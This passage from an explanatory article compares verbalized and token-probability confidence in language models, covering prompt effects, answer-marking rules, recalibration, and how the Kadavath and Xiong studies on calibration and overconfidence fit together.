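Changing the prompt affected ECE in individual combinations, but not always in the same direction. It clearly reversed which measure had the better ECE in eight of the 20 combinations, and which had the better AUROC in eight. The AUROC of token probability was higher after the original prompt in all 20, so the prompt changed how token probability ranked the answers as well as how high the values were.

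Most of this improvement came from the instruction to keep the guess short. In a related comparison, adding that instruction to the question raised the AUROC of token probability from 0.55 to 0.72. Also asking for a probability made little difference to the ranking. One likely reason the instruction helps is that a chat model normally begins a full sentence after a bare question, so a short guess gets a low probability because of its form, whether or not it is right.

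Kim and Kang also varied other parts of the method and measured how much each one changed the gap between verbalized and token-probability confidence.

| What changed | Change in ECE gap | Change in AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt before the guess | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Rule for marking answers, question alone | 0.181 | 0.033 |
| Rule for marking answers, original prompt | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| Way of combining token probabilities, question alone | 0.054 | 0.070 |
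| Way of combining token probabilities, original prompt | 0.060 | 0.026 |
| Formula for ECE | at most 0.027 | none |

The marking rule affects ECE because it changes accuracy. Requiring an exact match with an accepted answer lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points. After the question alone, token-probability confidence was usually too low and verbalized confidence too high, so the drop brought accuracy closer to the token probabilities and further from the verbalized values. After the original prompt, both confidence measures were too high, so ECE worsened by about the same amount for both. The marking rule affected AUROC much less.

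Even after Kim and Kang used isotonic regression to recalibrate token probability separately for each prompt, its Brier score was 0.196 for the question alone and 0.170 for the original prompt. Applying a correction fitted for one prompt to the other was worse than fitting a new one, by 0.05 to 0.15 on average. An operator therefore has to recalibrate with the prompt the system will use.

Verbalized confidence can also depend on how an answer is written. Kim and Kang gave the models finished answers and asked only for the probability that each answer was correct. On trivia questions, using the standard form of a correct answer instead of the first listed alternative raised stated confidence by 11 percentage points. Across all four datasets, stated confidence was only 6 points higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong answer.

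The prompt's effect was at least as large in models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was much smaller when the models chose from lettered options. The AUROC gap then changed by 0.043 on average, and the prompt never reversed the comparison.

These findings may help explain why earlier studies disagree about which kind of confidence is better. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 of those studies, which contained 15 comparisons. The probability or agreement measure came from a prompt that did not ask for confidence in nine comparisons, and from a prompt that did in the other six. The studies also used different models, questions and metrics, so the review establishes only that the choice of prompt varies, not that it caused the disagreement.

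### "Mostly know what they know" and "overconfident"

Two early findings about language models seem to contradict each other. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions presented in the right format. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong and colleagues, 2023) reported that models tend to be overconfident when they state their confidence in words or numbers.

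Both findings are about calibration rather than ranking, and the main difference is the source of the confidence values. Kadavath and colleagues used probabilities from inside the model, such as the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer was correct. Xiong and colleagues found overconfidence in verbalized confidence. A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and still write numbers that are too high. The two studies also tested different models on different questions.

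Good calibration supports the claim that models "know what they know" only if their confidence varies, which Model B's does not. When a well-calibrated model's confidence varies, its more confident answers are right more often, so it must have some metacognitive sensitivity, but ECE alone does not measure how much.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question, without showing them a proposed answer. According to Anthropic's summary, the models did this well and the ability partly transferred to new tasks, although their predictions were poorly calibrated there. A model's predictions can therefore help separate questions it can answer from those it can't, even when the predicted probabilities are wrong. However, these predictions are not type 2 judgments, because they concern questions rather than answers already given.

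An overconfident model can still have metacognitive sensitivity, as Model C illustrates. Xiong and colleagues therefore measured calibration with ECE and separately used AUROC and areas under precision-recall curves to test whether confidence predicted errors.

In Kim and Kang's data, models stated an average confidence of 91% in their right answers and 81% in their wrong ones. Their confidence in wrong answers was far too high, but the difference still gave verbalized confidence an AUROC of 0.70. For the same answers, token probabilities were mostly too low after the question alone and always too high, on average, after the original prompt. Whether these models count as overconfident therefore depends on the kind of confidence measured and, for token probabilities, on the prompt.
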